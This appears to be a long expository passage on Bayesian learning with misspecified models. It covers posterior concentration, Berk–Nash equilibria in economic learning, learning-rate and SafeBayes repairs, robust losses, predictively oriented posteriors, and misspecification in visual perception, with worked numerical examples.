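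This is compatible with Berk's theorem, which requires the law of large numbers to hold for all the models at once. That condition fails for an infinite list of classifiers like this one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that the posterior concentrates near the KL-closest model in some infinite-dimensional families, but under stronger conditions than a correct model would need. The failure also depends on the false assumption about errors. Grünwald and Langford point out that if the assumption had been true, the same learner with the same prior would have found the good classifier. They also consider fixing the problem by adding every mixture of the original models to the family. The posterior then converges to the KL-closest mixture, but this mixture may classify worse than the best classifier on the original list, as in the spam example.

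Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians have mostly used this way of building a probability model with classifiers that output real numbers, while the classifiers in their example output only yes or no. Grünwald and van Ommen later found a related failure in ordinary regression, so the problem is harder to dismiss as an oddity of the construction.

### Learners who choose their own data

In all these cases, the data don't depend on what the learner believes. A shopkeeper, however, sees sales only at the prices the shop has charged. When the shopkeeper's model is wrong, the best-fitting parameter depends on those prices, just as it depended on where the data lay for the straight line. The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that the actions of such a learner can cycle forever. Jin explains that this happens because the parameter that best fits the data from each action makes another action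 look better.

In a numerical example from Esponda and Pouzo, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, which lie on the line 42 − 4 × price. But the monopolist considers only lines that start between 33 and 40 and fall by 3 to 3.5 units for each unit of price. If the price stays at 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price. This line correctly predicts sales at the low price, but it predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. So the monopolist raises the price, sells 2 units and earns 20. Every line that best fits sales at the high price makes the low price look more profitable, so the monopolist never settles on either price.

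Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium to describe where such learners can settle. It consists of a strategy, which may mix several actions at random, and a belief. The strategy must be optimal given the belief. The belief must put all its weight on the parameters closest to the truth in KL divergence, averaged over actions according to how often the strategy uses each one. They prove that at least one such equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

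The monopolist has only one, in which it charges the low price 35 times out of 36 and believes in the line 40 − (10/3) × price. With this belief, it expects revenue of 66.67 from either price. If it charges the low price more often than this, the best-fitting line flattens and it tries the high price again. Poor sales at the high price then steepen the line. The real average revenue is also 66.67, so the accounts match the monopolist's expectations, but it would earn 68 by always charging the low price of 2. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) tracks how often the learner takes each action, because the action never settles in cases like this.

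Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows that even varied data do not always correct a wrong model. An instructor praises or criticises students after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the instructor praises everyone above average and criticises everyone below it, students do on average about 0.8 better after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise, only because extreme performances tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The instructor's model leaves out this regression to the mean, so its best-fitting explanation is that criticism helps and praise harms. In equilibrium, the instructor also criticises some above-average performances. If the penalty for criticising a good performance is close to zero, the instructor criticises nearly everyone.

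A wrong model can also be good enough for the decision at hand. Suppose the tax rate rises with income, but a worker with unlimited data thinks it is constant. If the worker fits a line through zero, the slope approximates the average tax rate. This is lower than the marginal rate (the rate on an extra unit of income), so the worker puts in too much effort. If the line may have an intercept, the model is still false, but the slope equals the expected marginal rate near the worker's usual income (under the normal distributions that Esponda and Pouzo assume), and the worker chooses exactly the right effort.

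### An overconfident worker

In 2018, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack studied a learner who is certain of a wrong value for their own ability and learns about something else. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) describes a linear version, in which ability is the intercept of a line and the learner estimates its slope. An invented example shows how learning can make decisions worse.

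Suppose a worker's average output is ability + return × effort, and effort x costs x²/2. The best effort then equals the return. Ability and the return are both really 10. The worker starts with the correct belief about the return but is certain that ability is 31. For simplicity, assume the worker keeps to one level of effort long enough to learn its average output, then revises the estimate of the return to the value that best explains that output.

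| Believed return, and so effort | Expected output | Actual output | Output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 131 | 110 | 60.0 |
| 7.9 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 57.8 |
| 7.34 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 56.5 |
| 7.14 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 55.9 |
| 7 (limit) | 80 | 80 | 55.5 |

The worker starts out overestimating their ability but chooses the best possible level of effort. Output is lower than expected, and because the worker never doubts their ability, they conclude that effort produces less than they thought. They then work less, so the overestimated ability accounts for a larger share of predicted output, and the estimated return to effort has to fall further. The process stops when expected and actual output agree at 80, leaving no surprise that might make the worker reconsider. A worker with the same false belief who ignored the data and kept effort at 10 would earn more.

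A return of 3 is another Berk–Nash equilibrium for this worker, since expected and actual output would both be 40. But any small departure from it grows: an effort of 3.1 leads to an estimate of 3.23, and the estimates keep rising toward 7. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) models a society that is certain of a wrong value for one quantity and learns another. It finds that beliefs almost surely converge to stable equilibria, where small departures do not grow. Beliefs have a positive chance of reaching each stable equilibrium, and that chance approaches one as the prior becomes more concentrated around it.

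Convergence is harder to guarantee in general. For learners with finitely many actions, Jin proves that any action they settle on must be the best response to a belief in the simplest and most robust of the explanations that fit equally well. Sometimes no such action exists, and the learner's actions cycle. Jin shows that this can happen even when the family of models contains the truth, though only for parameter values with total prior probability zero. Jin also cites a 2025 result by Giacomo Lanzani in which a learner's concern about misspecification itself produces cycles, and a 2026 result by Drew Fudenberg and Florian Mudekereza in which penalising complex models can remove such cycles.

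### Getting stuck with a correct model

Kaji and colleagues show that a learner can get stuck even without the false certainty that seems to cause the overconfident worker's mistake. Their learner has a correct linear model, gives some probability to every combination of intercept and slope, and updates by Bayes' rule. If the worker were such a learner, the results at an effort of 7 would still fit an ability of 31 with a return of 7 exactly as well as an ability of 10 with a return of 10. The worker could distinguish the two only by changing effort.

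More data can fail to correct the estimated slope because the learner's own actions stop varying. Each observation increases the precision of the estimate in proportion to the squared gap between the current action and the average of past actions. As beliefs settle, actions change less, so new observations add even less precision. Kaji and colleagues prove that, for almost every true parameter value that meets their conditions, the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability one. Learners with the same prior and the same preferences can end up overconfident or underconfident, depending only on the outcomes they see. The theorem shows only that the limit is not exactly right, so some of these learners may still end up close to the truth.

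The conditions are that the action depends smoothly on beliefs when uncertainty is small, and that it responds to changes in the estimated slope that leave the predicted outcome of the current action unchanged. A person who maximises each period's expected payoff, with smoothly rising costs of effort, meets both. Kaji and colleagues note that complete learning can be likely under a rule that always aims for a fixed predicted outcome, which does not meet both conditions.

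Their learner also never chooses an action to gain information. A companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), studies learners who plan ahead and value that information. It notes that the truth is typically only one of many equilibrium beliefs. For example, suppose ability and return are both 10, and let b be the believed return. For someone who maximises each period's payoff, believing that ability is 10 + 10b − b² and the return is b is an equilibrium, provided the person could choose effort b.

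## What does Bayes' rule deliver when the model is known to be false, and can it be repaired?

Berk's theorem describes where the posterior ends up when every candidate is false, but not what the posterior's probabilities mean. After seeing 70 shiny floors out of 100, the observer with two candidate rates gives the 80% candidate a probability of 0.9999998. If the observer knows that neither candidate is right, this number can't be a degree of belief that the true rate is 80%, which should be zero. The philosopher Olav Vassend called this the interpretive problem in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2019).

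### What the probabilities could mean

In 2013 the statistician Stephen Walker proposed interpreting the probability of a parameter value as the probability that it is the closest to the truth in KL divergence. Vassend discusses a more general version that allows other senses of closeness. Under this interpretation, the observer can sensibly hold beliefs about which of the two candidates is closer to the truth, since one must be unless they tie.

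Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "80% is the closer candidate" does not imply that 80% of dry floors shine. The 80% candidate is closer in KL divergence whenever the true rate is above 61.3%. Suppose that before counting, the observer thought every true rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 70 shiny floors out of 100, the probability that the true rate exceeds 61.3% is about 96%, so the odds that 80% is the closer candidate are about 25 to one. Applying Bayes' rule to the two candidates alone gives 5.7 million to one. Both calculations favour 80%, but the second is far too confident if read as the odds that 80% is closer. The first calculation required beliefs about every possible rate, which amounts to having a better model.

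The answer also depends on how the observer measures closeness. Vassend concludes that practical purposes partly determine which probabilities are rational to hold.

In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi treat a model as a set of assumptions and the posterior as what follows from them. The statistician then tests the assumptions against the data and revises them if they fail. The usual test is a posterior predictive check. The statistician draws a parameter value from the posterior, simulates a new data set from the model with that value, and repeats this many times to see whether the real data look like the simulated ones.

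The learner from the previous section assumed a variance of 1 for 100 measurements whose true variance was 4. Data sets simulated from this learner's posterior mostly have variances between 0.7 and 1.3, while the real data have a variance of about 4, so the learner could see that something was wrong by comparing variances. Comparing only the means would not reveal the problem, because the posterior is centred on the mean of the real data.

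A check can find only the faults that the chosen comparison is sensitive to. It also tends to be lenient, because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. A failed check doesn't provide a better model, or show how far to trust the current posterior when a decision has to be made now.

### The posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem

A third answer is that the posterior is the distribution that best balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior, rather than a description of which hypothesis is true. A 2016 paper by Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker gives this account, which Jewson considers the clearest explanation of what Bayesian analysis with a misspecified model means.

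Let π be the prior, let ρ be any distribution over the parameter θ, and choose ρ to minimise

E_ρ[ −w log p(x | θ) ] + KL(ρ‖π).

The first term is the average log loss on the data x, multiplied by a positive number w. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Writing out both terms as one sum gives

Σ_θ ρ(θ) log [ ρ(θ) / ( π(θ) p(x | θ)ʷ ) ] = KL(ρ‖π_w) − log Z_w,

where

π_w(θ) = π(θ) p(x | θ)ʷ / Z_w

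and Z_w is the constant that makes π_w sum to one. Only the KL divergence depends on ρ, and it is smallest when ρ equals π_w. With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule. For other values of w it is a generalised posterior, and w is its learning rate. A learning rate below 1 makes the data count for less, and at zero the learner would never move from the prior.

The derivation does not assume that the model is true. Its two terms, log loss and a KL divergence penalty, still need a defence, and Jewson gives the usual one. With the KL penalty, updating on the data in two batches gives the same posterior as updating on all of them at once. Log loss is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability assigned to the observed outcome.

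But this argument justifies the posterior only for someone who wants to minimise that particular sum, and it gives no reason to prefer w = 1. If the likelihood is just a loss, multiplying that loss by a constant leaves the best parameter unchanged but changes how confident the posterior is. Jewson notes that the general framework does not guarantee meaningful uncertainty.

### What a learning rate can correct

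Because w is free, we can choose it to correct the posterior's width. For the learner with the wrong variance, raising the likelihood to the power w makes 100 measurements count as 100w, so with a flat prior the posterior standard deviation becomes √(1/(100w)). Setting w = 1/4 gives 0.2, the actual standard deviation of the sample mean, so the 95% intervals cover the true mean 95% of the time.

In the notation of the previous section, the generalised posterior has variance of about V⁻¹/(wn) in large samples, while the estimate's actual sampling variance is about V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. With one parameter, the two are equal if w = V/J, which is 1/4 here. With several parameters, a single w can make the two covariance matrices equal only if J is a multiple of V.

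Suppose the learner estimates two unrelated means from 100 measurements each and assumes a variance of 1 for both, when the true variances are 4 and 1. The first mean needs w = 1/4 and the second needs w = 1, so no single w is right for both. Using 1/4 corrects the 95% intervals for the first mean but makes those for the second twice as wide as necessary, so they cover the truth 99.99% of the time. Using 1 leaves coverage for the first mean at 67%. Using 0.4 gives coverage of about 88% for the first mean and 99.8% for the second.

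Jewson lists several ways of choosing w, such as aiming for the right coverage in repeated samples. He also describes methods that adjust the whole curvature of the log-likelihood, which lets them match the sandwich covariance for every parameter. All of these methods address the posterior's spread around its centre. The learning rate matters more in problems where the centre itself is badly wrong.

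### A regression that goes wrong

Grünwald and Langford used an artificial example to show that a false assumption about errors can permanently impair classifiers. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression, one of the most widely used models in statistics.

The learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 inputs. It averages over 51 nested models, which use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumes that Y is a weighted sum of the inputs it uses plus normal noise with the same variance everywhere. The weights and the variance have standard priors.

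In the control experiment this assumption is true. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/40. In the other experiment, each observation has an independent 50% chance of having all its inputs and Y exactly zero. Otherwise it is generated as in the control, but with noise variance 1/20, so the average noise variance is still 1/40.

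The only false assumption is that the noise is equally large everywhere. The family contains the true weights, and the model closest to the truth in KL divergence has those weights. That model also correctly predicts its own average squared error. There are no outliers, and half of the observations lie exactly on the true line.

When the model is correct, ordinary Bayes works very well. When it is wrong, the posterior puts high probability on models with far too many inputs, and its predictions are much less accurate than it implies. Grünwald and van Ommen report in their paper's supplementary material that, until about 100 observations, its squared error is about three times that of the best model. The learner eventually recovers, but recovery takes much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. In the control experiment, the extra inputs make almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen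 take these results as strong evidence that a learner with infinitely many possible inputs would never recover, but they haven't proved it.

### Good predictions from bad models

This failure is puzzling. A 1998 theorem by Andrew Barron implies that, with a reasonable prior, a Bayesian learner's total log loss can't be much worse on average than that of the best single model, even if all the models are wrong. In this family, a single model with nearly the lowest log loss also has nearly the lowest squared error, so it seems the learner's squared error should be low.

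But the learner predicts with a mixture of models, and a mixture need not resemble any single model in the family. Models with different weights make the same prediction for Y when all the inputs are zero, because the weights are then multiplied by zero, but they disagree everywhere else. A mixture of many such models can therefore give confident predictions at these easy points and less confident ones elsewhere, which no single model in the family can do. Its log loss at the easy points is low enough to outweigh the higher loss caused by the wrong weights.

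Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression. The mixture predicts the data better than the best single model, although most of the models in it are much worse. This would almost never happen if the learner's assumptions were true. Under the true model, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the true model's probability has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it reaches eᴷ is at most e⁻ᴷ. In one of their runs, the mixture was ahead by more than 30 units of log loss after about 90 observations, which under those assumptions should happen less than once in ten trillion runs.

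Hypercompression requires "bad misspecification", in which some mixture of the models is closer to the truth than any single model. If no mixture is closer, the misspecification is benign, and the posterior will concentrate near the best model if the prior puts enough weight there.

### Why a lower learning rate helps

Grünwald and van Ommen show that a generalised posterior with a small enough w is also an ordinary posterior for a different model, and that this other model is correct. For each parameter θ, define

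p⁽ʷ⁾(x | θ) = q(x) [ p(x | θ) / p(x | θ*) ]ʷ,

where q is the true process and θ* is the KL-closest parameter. At θ = θ* the bracket equals 1, so the new family contains the truth. When the learner applies Bayes' rule to it, q(x) and p(x | θ*) appear in every term and cancel, which leaves the prior times p(x | θ)ʷ. Nobody could write this family down without knowing the truth, but nobody has to, since the posterior doesn't depend on the unknown parts.

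This works only if the new "probabilities" add up to no more than 1. If they add up to less, the remainder can go to an imaginary outcome that never happens. In the building where 70% of dry floors shine, the 80% candidate is KL-closest. For the 40% candidate with w = 1, the total is therefore 0.7 × (0.4/0.8) + 0.3 × (0.6/0.2) = 1.25, which is too large. With w = 0.4, the total is 0.7 × 0.758 + 0.3 × 1.552 = 0.996, which meets the condition. Ordinary Bayes finds the 80% candidate in this building anyway. The guarantee matters when the family is so large that some bad model, or some mixture of bad models, is likely to fit well by luck.

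The drawback is that the posterior concentrates more slowly. If w is 0.4, it may need about two and a half times as much data to concentrate to the same degree.

The largest safe w depends on the unknown truth, so it has to be estimated. Treating w as one more unknown and inferring it by Bayesian means failed badly in the regression experiments. Bayesian inference favors whichever w gives the mixture the lowest log loss, and hypercompression makes that loss lowest near w = 1.

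Their alternative, SafeBayes, tries a range of learning rates. For each one, it predicts every observation from the earlier ones and calculates the average log loss of a single model drawn at random from the posterior, rather than the log loss of the mixture. A collection of bad models therefore gets a bad score, even if they predict well together. SafeBayes picks the learning rate w with the lowest total loss. In a simpler version of the experiment with 100 observations, it chose about 0.4.

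SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations in the main experiment as in the control experiment to reach a given squared error. That is about the best one could hope for, because half of the observations in the main experiment carry almost no information. With the correct model, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

When the learner used all 50 inputs instead of averaging over smaller models, SafeBayes outperformed ordinary Bayes even though the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen traced this surprising result to a prior under which weights were typically much larger than the true ones. When they drew the true weights from the prior, ordinary Bayes did at least as well as any other method, and SafeBayes did nearly as well.

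It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own design "evilly chosen". The failure was smaller but persisted when they gave the easy points a little spread. One prior from the statistical literature prevented the failure with 50% easy points but not with a somewhat higher share. Several popular non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model also had severe problems, so the fault is not unique to Bayes' rule. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide, who found that ordinary Bayes overfitted daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, and that SafeBayes did substantially better.

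The theory behind SafeBayes is incomplete too. The proof that it finds a good learning rate requires a limit on how much the models' probabilities can differ, which normal distributions violate. The proof also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far rather than to the latest one. Grünwald and van Ommen say that relying on SafeBayes beyond these conditions takes a leap of faith. The chosen w also depends on the order of the data, even when the order means nothing.

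### Admitting that the model is only roughly right

A fixed learning rate slows learning, but the posterior still becomes certain eventually. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior can prevent this. As Jewson explains, it conditions on the event that data from the model would be close to the observed data, rather than equal to them. When closeness is measured by KL divergence and the allowed distance is itself uncertain, the result is approximately a generalised posterior with w = α/(α + n). The number α expresses how far the user trusts the model. The data never count for more than α observations, however large n becomes.

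With α = 50, a hundred floors count as about 33. The observer's odds for the 80% candidate fall from 5.7 million to one to about 180 to one, and if 70% of floors keep shining, the odds will never rise much above 2,400 to one. These odds seem more reasonable for a candidate known to be wrong. But if 80% is the true rate, the observer discards nearly all the information in a large sample. The posterior can also be centred in the wrong place, because a false likelihood still determines which candidate the discounted evidence favours.

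### Replacing the log loss

Log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so a few observations to which the model assigns almost no probability can determine the result. Suppose 95% of measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a recording fault changes the other 5% to 10. A learner who fits a normal distribution with variance 1 will become certain that the mean is 0.5.

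The optimisation form of Bayes' rule allows other losses. One popular choice, based on what Jewson calls the β-divergence, is

ℓ(x, θ) = −(1/β) p(x | θ)^β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ p(y | θ)^(1+β) dy,

with β above zero. As β approaches zero it becomes equivalent to log loss. For the normal model, the best-fitting mean is a weighted average in which each observation has weight p(x | θ)^β. With β = 0.5, a measurement of 10 has e⁻²⁵ times the weight of one at 0, so the faulty measurements have practically no influence and the learner settles on a mean of almost exactly 0.

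This loss comes from a proper scoring rule, so if the model is correct the learner still finds the true parameter, but less efficiently. For a normal mean with β = 0.5, the variance of the estimate is (1.5²/2)^1.5 = 1.19 times the minimum, so the learner needs about 19% more data for the same precision. The learner must also choose a learning rate again, because the new loss has no natural scale.

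Whether 0 is a better answer than 0.5 depends on what the measurements are. If the tens are recording errors, 0 is better. But if they are real insurance claims and the learner wants the average cost of a claim, 0.5 is correct and the robust method has discarded the expensive claims.

When the learner cares about a specific decision, it can use the loss from that decision. In the spam filter example, log loss strongly favoured the less accurate of two models. If the loss is the number of mistakes instead, each extra mistake divides a model's odds by eʷ. The less accurate model made 40 more mistakes in a hundred messages, so the odds favour the more accurate model by e⁴⁰ʷ to one. But the resulting distribution is no longer about how often spam arrives, so it would be useless for deciding how much storage to set aside for spam.

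### Learning a mixture instead of a model

The methods so far either look for the single best member of the family or limit how certain the learner can become about it. If a mixture of members can be closer to the truth than any single member, a learner who mainly wants to predict might look for the best mixture instead.

Stacking does this for a list of candidates by choosing the weights that make the weighted average of their predictions score best in cross-validation. In the building where 70% of dry floors shine, Bayesian averaging eventually puts all its weight on the 80% candidate. Stacking gives that candidate a weight of 0.75 and the 40% candidate 0.25, so the combined prediction is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. The excess log loss falls from 0.028 per floor to zero.

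Stacking weights are not probabilities that a candidate is true, and stacking converges more slowly on a correct candidate than the ordinary posterior does. Suppose 80% of dry floors really shine. If 80 of a hundred dry floors shine, the ordinary posterior odds for the correct candidate are about 3 × 10¹⁴ to one. But in a little under half of all samples of a hundred, fewer than 80 will shine, and in those samples stacking gives the false candidate an average weight of about 0.09.

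McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply a similar idea to whole families of models. With log loss, their posterior is the distribution ρ that minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σ_θ ρ(θ) p(xᵢ | θ) ] + KL(ρ‖π)/n.

The predictively oriented posterior differs from the ordinary Bayesian posterior only in that it averages the models' predictions before taking the log loss, rather than taking each model's log loss and then averaging. Each model's weight therefore depends on how much it contributes to the mixture. As data accumulate, the predictively oriented posterior approaches the best mixture, and it shrinks to a point only if no mixture improves on the best single model.

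In one example, the effect of an input in a regression is +2 for half of the observations and −2 for the other half. An ordinary posterior for a single slope would eventually concentrate on an effect of zero, which is wrong for every observation. The predictively oriented posterior can keep weight around both +2 and −2.

McLatchie and colleagues argue that this is closer to how scientists think about uncertainty. Cosmologists whose standard model predicts the wrong expansion rate for the universe don't become more confident in it when they collect more measurements it can't explain.

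Under certain conditions and with enough data, the method provably predicts better than comparable Bayesian methods whenever some mixture of models beats the best single model. If the model is correct, the method loses at most an amount that shrinks roughly as log n/√n. Its predictions are guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run only if some mixture reproduces the true process exactly. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, where probably no mixture did so, its prediction intervals for redshift still had far better coverage than those of ordinary Bayes.

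The standard way to compute this posterior is to simulate many interacting particles, and McLatchie and colleagues say that simple versions of this method are infeasible for problems with many parameters. The learner also has to go back to the old data to update the posterior with a new observation.

It can also be hard to interpret. When a logistic curve was fitted to 5,988 golf putts, the posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. One proposed explanation is that there may be two groups of professional golfers, but the peaks could also appear because a single logistic curve has the wrong shape. The result is good evidence that the model is missing something, but weaker evidence about what is missing.

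### Right about what?

These repairs give different results for the learner with the wrong variance. A normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean is normally distributed with variance 3 is a normal distribution with variance 4. The predictively oriented posterior for the mean will therefore approach a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, however many measurements arrive.

| Method, for 100 measurements | Standard deviation of posterior for the mean | 95% intervals that contain the true mean | 95% intervals that contain the next measurement |
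|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes, variance fixed at 1 | 0.1 | 67% | 67% |
| Learning rate of 1/4 | 0.2 | 95% | 68% |
| Predictively oriented posterior (large-sample limit) | 1.73 | almost 100% | 95% |
| Ordinary Bayes, variance estimated | 0.2 | 95% | 95% |

The learning rate of 1/4 is right for estimating the mean but nearly useless for predicting the next measurement. The predictively oriented posterior is good for prediction but poor for estimating the mean. Only the method in the last row does well on both, because it replaces the false assumption, as Gelman and Shalizi would recommend.

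That option isn't always available or worth the trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that many useful models are obviously wrong, such as language models that predict each word from only the previous three, and nobody expects to fix every fault in them. They think SafeBayes can get the best possible predictions out of such a model. They also think that if SafeBayes chooses a learning rate far below 1, someone who wants to understand the data should take it as a warning that the model needs revision.

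In ordinary Bayesian inference, one posterior is meant to serve every decision. Grünwald and van Ommen observe that using it this way implies that one's beliefs are correct in every respect. Someone who knows the model is false has to choose which respects matter, and the data can't settle that choice. Even the regression learner needed no repair if the only goal was low log loss. Some goals may also conflict. If a distribution is skewed and the model can't represent the skew, predicting well under squared error and under absolute error can require different parameters, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how one posterior could concentrate on both.

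## How do errors about image formation become errors of perception?

The false assumptions discussed so far mostly concern how often things happen or how much measurements vary. A perceiver also needs assumptions about how images form, because an object's image depends partly on the light, the viewpoint and the eye. A perceiver who is wrong about these will misjudge the object, even with a perfectly sharp image and more time to look.

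### From a scene to an image

In *Generative Models for Active Vision*, Parr, Sajid and colleagues (2021) ask what someone would need to know to generate the image on the retina. Their account starts with the room, whereas accounts of vision usually start at the eye and work inwards. The room makes some objects more likely than others, and each object has a shape, size, orientation and position. The image also depends on where the observer stands and where the eyes point.

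Light adds further steps. The illumination of a surface is the amount of light that reaches each unit of its area. It is greatest when the surface faces the source, and falls with the cosine of the angle as the surface tilts away. The surface reflects some fraction of this light, called its reflectance. A matte surface looks equally bright from every direction, and in convenient units its brightness in the image, or luminance, is

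luminance = strength of source × cos(tilt) × reflectance.

A glossy surface also reflects some light as a mirror does, so its appearance depends on its surroundings and on the viewer's position. Projection then maps a point at sideways position X and distance Z to an image position proportional to X/Z, so doubling both X and Z leaves the image position unchanged. The lens then spreads each point into a small blur, and the receptors add noise.

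Many scenes give the same image because reflectance, illumination and surface orientation reach the eye only in combination. A luminance of 40 could come from a surface of reflectance 0.8 facing a source of strength 50, a surface of reflectance 0.4 facing a source of strength 100, or a surface of reflectance 0.8 tilted 60° away from that stronger source. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2011) gives examples involving shape and material. A strongly curved cylinder seen from a high angle can project the same outline as a flatter one seen from a low angle, while the same polished silver can look very different in different surroundings.

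Ambiguity also grows with the number of things the observer thinks might be present. Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, imagine pictures made of letters, bars and fragments of letters. On a white background, a few well-placed fragments look exactly like a letter B with a white bar across it. The fragments are the more likely explanation, because nothing else suggests an invisible bar. But if the bar is black and plainly visible, a whole B behind it is more likely than fragments that happen to line up with the bar's edges.

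### Grey paper or dim light?

Suppose a sheet of white paper with a reflectance of 0.8 lies under a lamp that gives an illumination of 50, so its luminance is 0.8 × 50 = 40. An observer who assumes an illumination of 100 divides 40 by 100 and sees paper with a reflectance of 0.4, which is a medium grey. The observer measured the luminance and did the division correctly, so the error comes entirely from the assumed illumination.

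This error doesn't affect some tasks. A darker sheet with a reflectance of 0.2 has a luminance of 10, so the observer judges its reflectance to be 0.1. The white sheet still seems four times as reflective as the dark one, so an observer who only wants to know which is lighter will be right.

The opposite mistake is sometimes easier to notice. If the illumination is 100 but the observer assumes 50, the white sheet has a luminance of 80 and an apparent reflectance of 1.6. No ordinary surface reflects more light than it receives, so the observer could conclude that something is wrong. The dark sheet would not reveal the error, because its apparent reflectance of 0.4 is possible.

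An observer who treats the illumination as unknown can do better. Suppose that illuminations of 50 and 100 are equally common, and that all reflectances from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Luminances then range evenly from 0 to 50 under the weaker light and from 0 to 100 under the stronger one, so a luminance near 40 is twice as likely under the weaker light. The posterior probability is 2/3 for a reflectance of 0.8 and 1/3 for 0.4, and the posterior mean is 0.67. Kersten and colleagues use the term discounting for this summing over latent variables that the task does not require. Someone judging the shade of paper would discount the illumination, but someone trying to work out where the light comes from would need to estimate it.

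### A perfect measurement read with the wrong model

The paper example is a special case of a problem that appears throughout perception and scientific imaging. Write x for a list of unknown quantities, such as the brightness of each point in a scene, and y for the measurements. In the linear case,

y = Ax + noise,

where A is a matrix, usually called the operator, that says how much each unknown contributes to each measurement. Suppose the observer uses a different matrix B. The noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the observer's prior for each unknown is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule then gives a normal posterior with

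mean = (BᵀB + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Bᵀ y,

covariance = σ² (BᵀB + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹.

Now let the noise shrink to zero. If the measurements would be enough to determine x under the observer's model, the covariance goes to zero, and the mean goes to

(BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀAx = x + (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ(A − B)x.

The last term is the error. It doesn't depend on the noise at all, so the observer becomes certain of a wrong answer.

With one unknown, A and B are just numbers. If a sensor has a true gain of 1 but the observer believes it is 0.8, the estimate is x/0.8, which is 25% too large. The table shows the results for a true value of 10 and a flat prior.

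| Standard deviation of noise | Average estimate | Reported standard deviation | 95% intervals that contain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.125 | practically none |

With a noisy sensor, the wrong gain hardly matters because the reported uncertainty is large enough to cover the resulting error. A less noisy sensor makes the intervals much less reliable, although the estimates vary less.

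With several unknowns, a small error in the operator can cause a large error in the estimate. In a simple example, two sensors view two neighbouring points of light. Each sensor receives all the light from its own point and, because of blur, 80% of the light from the other. The observer thinks this share is 90%. If the true brightnesses are 6 and 4, the sensors read 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2 and 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8. Under the observer's model, brightnesses of 6.74 and 2.74 would produce exactly these readings. The estimated total is only about 5% too small, but the estimated difference between the points is 4, twice the true value. Blur reduces differences in brightness, so an observer who overestimates the blur corrects too much and exaggerates those differences.

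In both examples, the wrong model reproduces the data perfectly, so a posterior predictive check would not detect the error. A second sensor can help if the observer isn't wrong about it in the same way. If two sensors both read 10 and the observer assumes gains of 0.8 and 1, the implied true values are 12.5 and 10. This disagreement shows that at least one assumption is false. For a person looking at an object, touch can be the second sensor.

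### Where does the light come from?

A round patch that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. Most people see a bump. Mazzilli and Schofield's *A cue-free method to probe human lighting biases* includes a photograph of a real hollow, lit from below, that looks like a bump.

Researchers can work out what direction of light a person assumes by rotating such patches. If the bright edge points in direction θ, the patch is a bump if the light comes from θ and a hollow if it comes from the opposite side. The odds in favour of a bump therefore equal the prior probability of light from θ divided by that of light from θ + 180°. A common choice of prior is the von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle, with its peak at μ and a concentration κ. The odds are then

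exp( 2κ cos(θ − μ) ).

*Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* found that the distribution of observers' assumed light directions peaked within about 3° of overhead on average and was about 69° wide at half its height, which corresponds to a κ of about 4. For a patch with its bright edge at the top, the formula gives odds of about 3,000 to one in favour of a bump. With the bright edge 80° clockwise from the top, the probability of a bump is 80%. If the assumed light moved 30° anticlockwise, that probability would fall to 6%, so a modest change in the assumed direction can reverse the perceived shape of the same image.

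Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, showed that experience can change the direction from which people assume light comes. Observers judged shaded discs by eye, then trained with discs they could also touch. A device made the discs feel like bumps or hollows consistent with light 30° to one side of the direction each observer had originally assumed. When observers judged by eye alone again, their assumed light direction had shifted towards the trained one. The training also changed how light or dark the surfaces of a different stimulus appeared.

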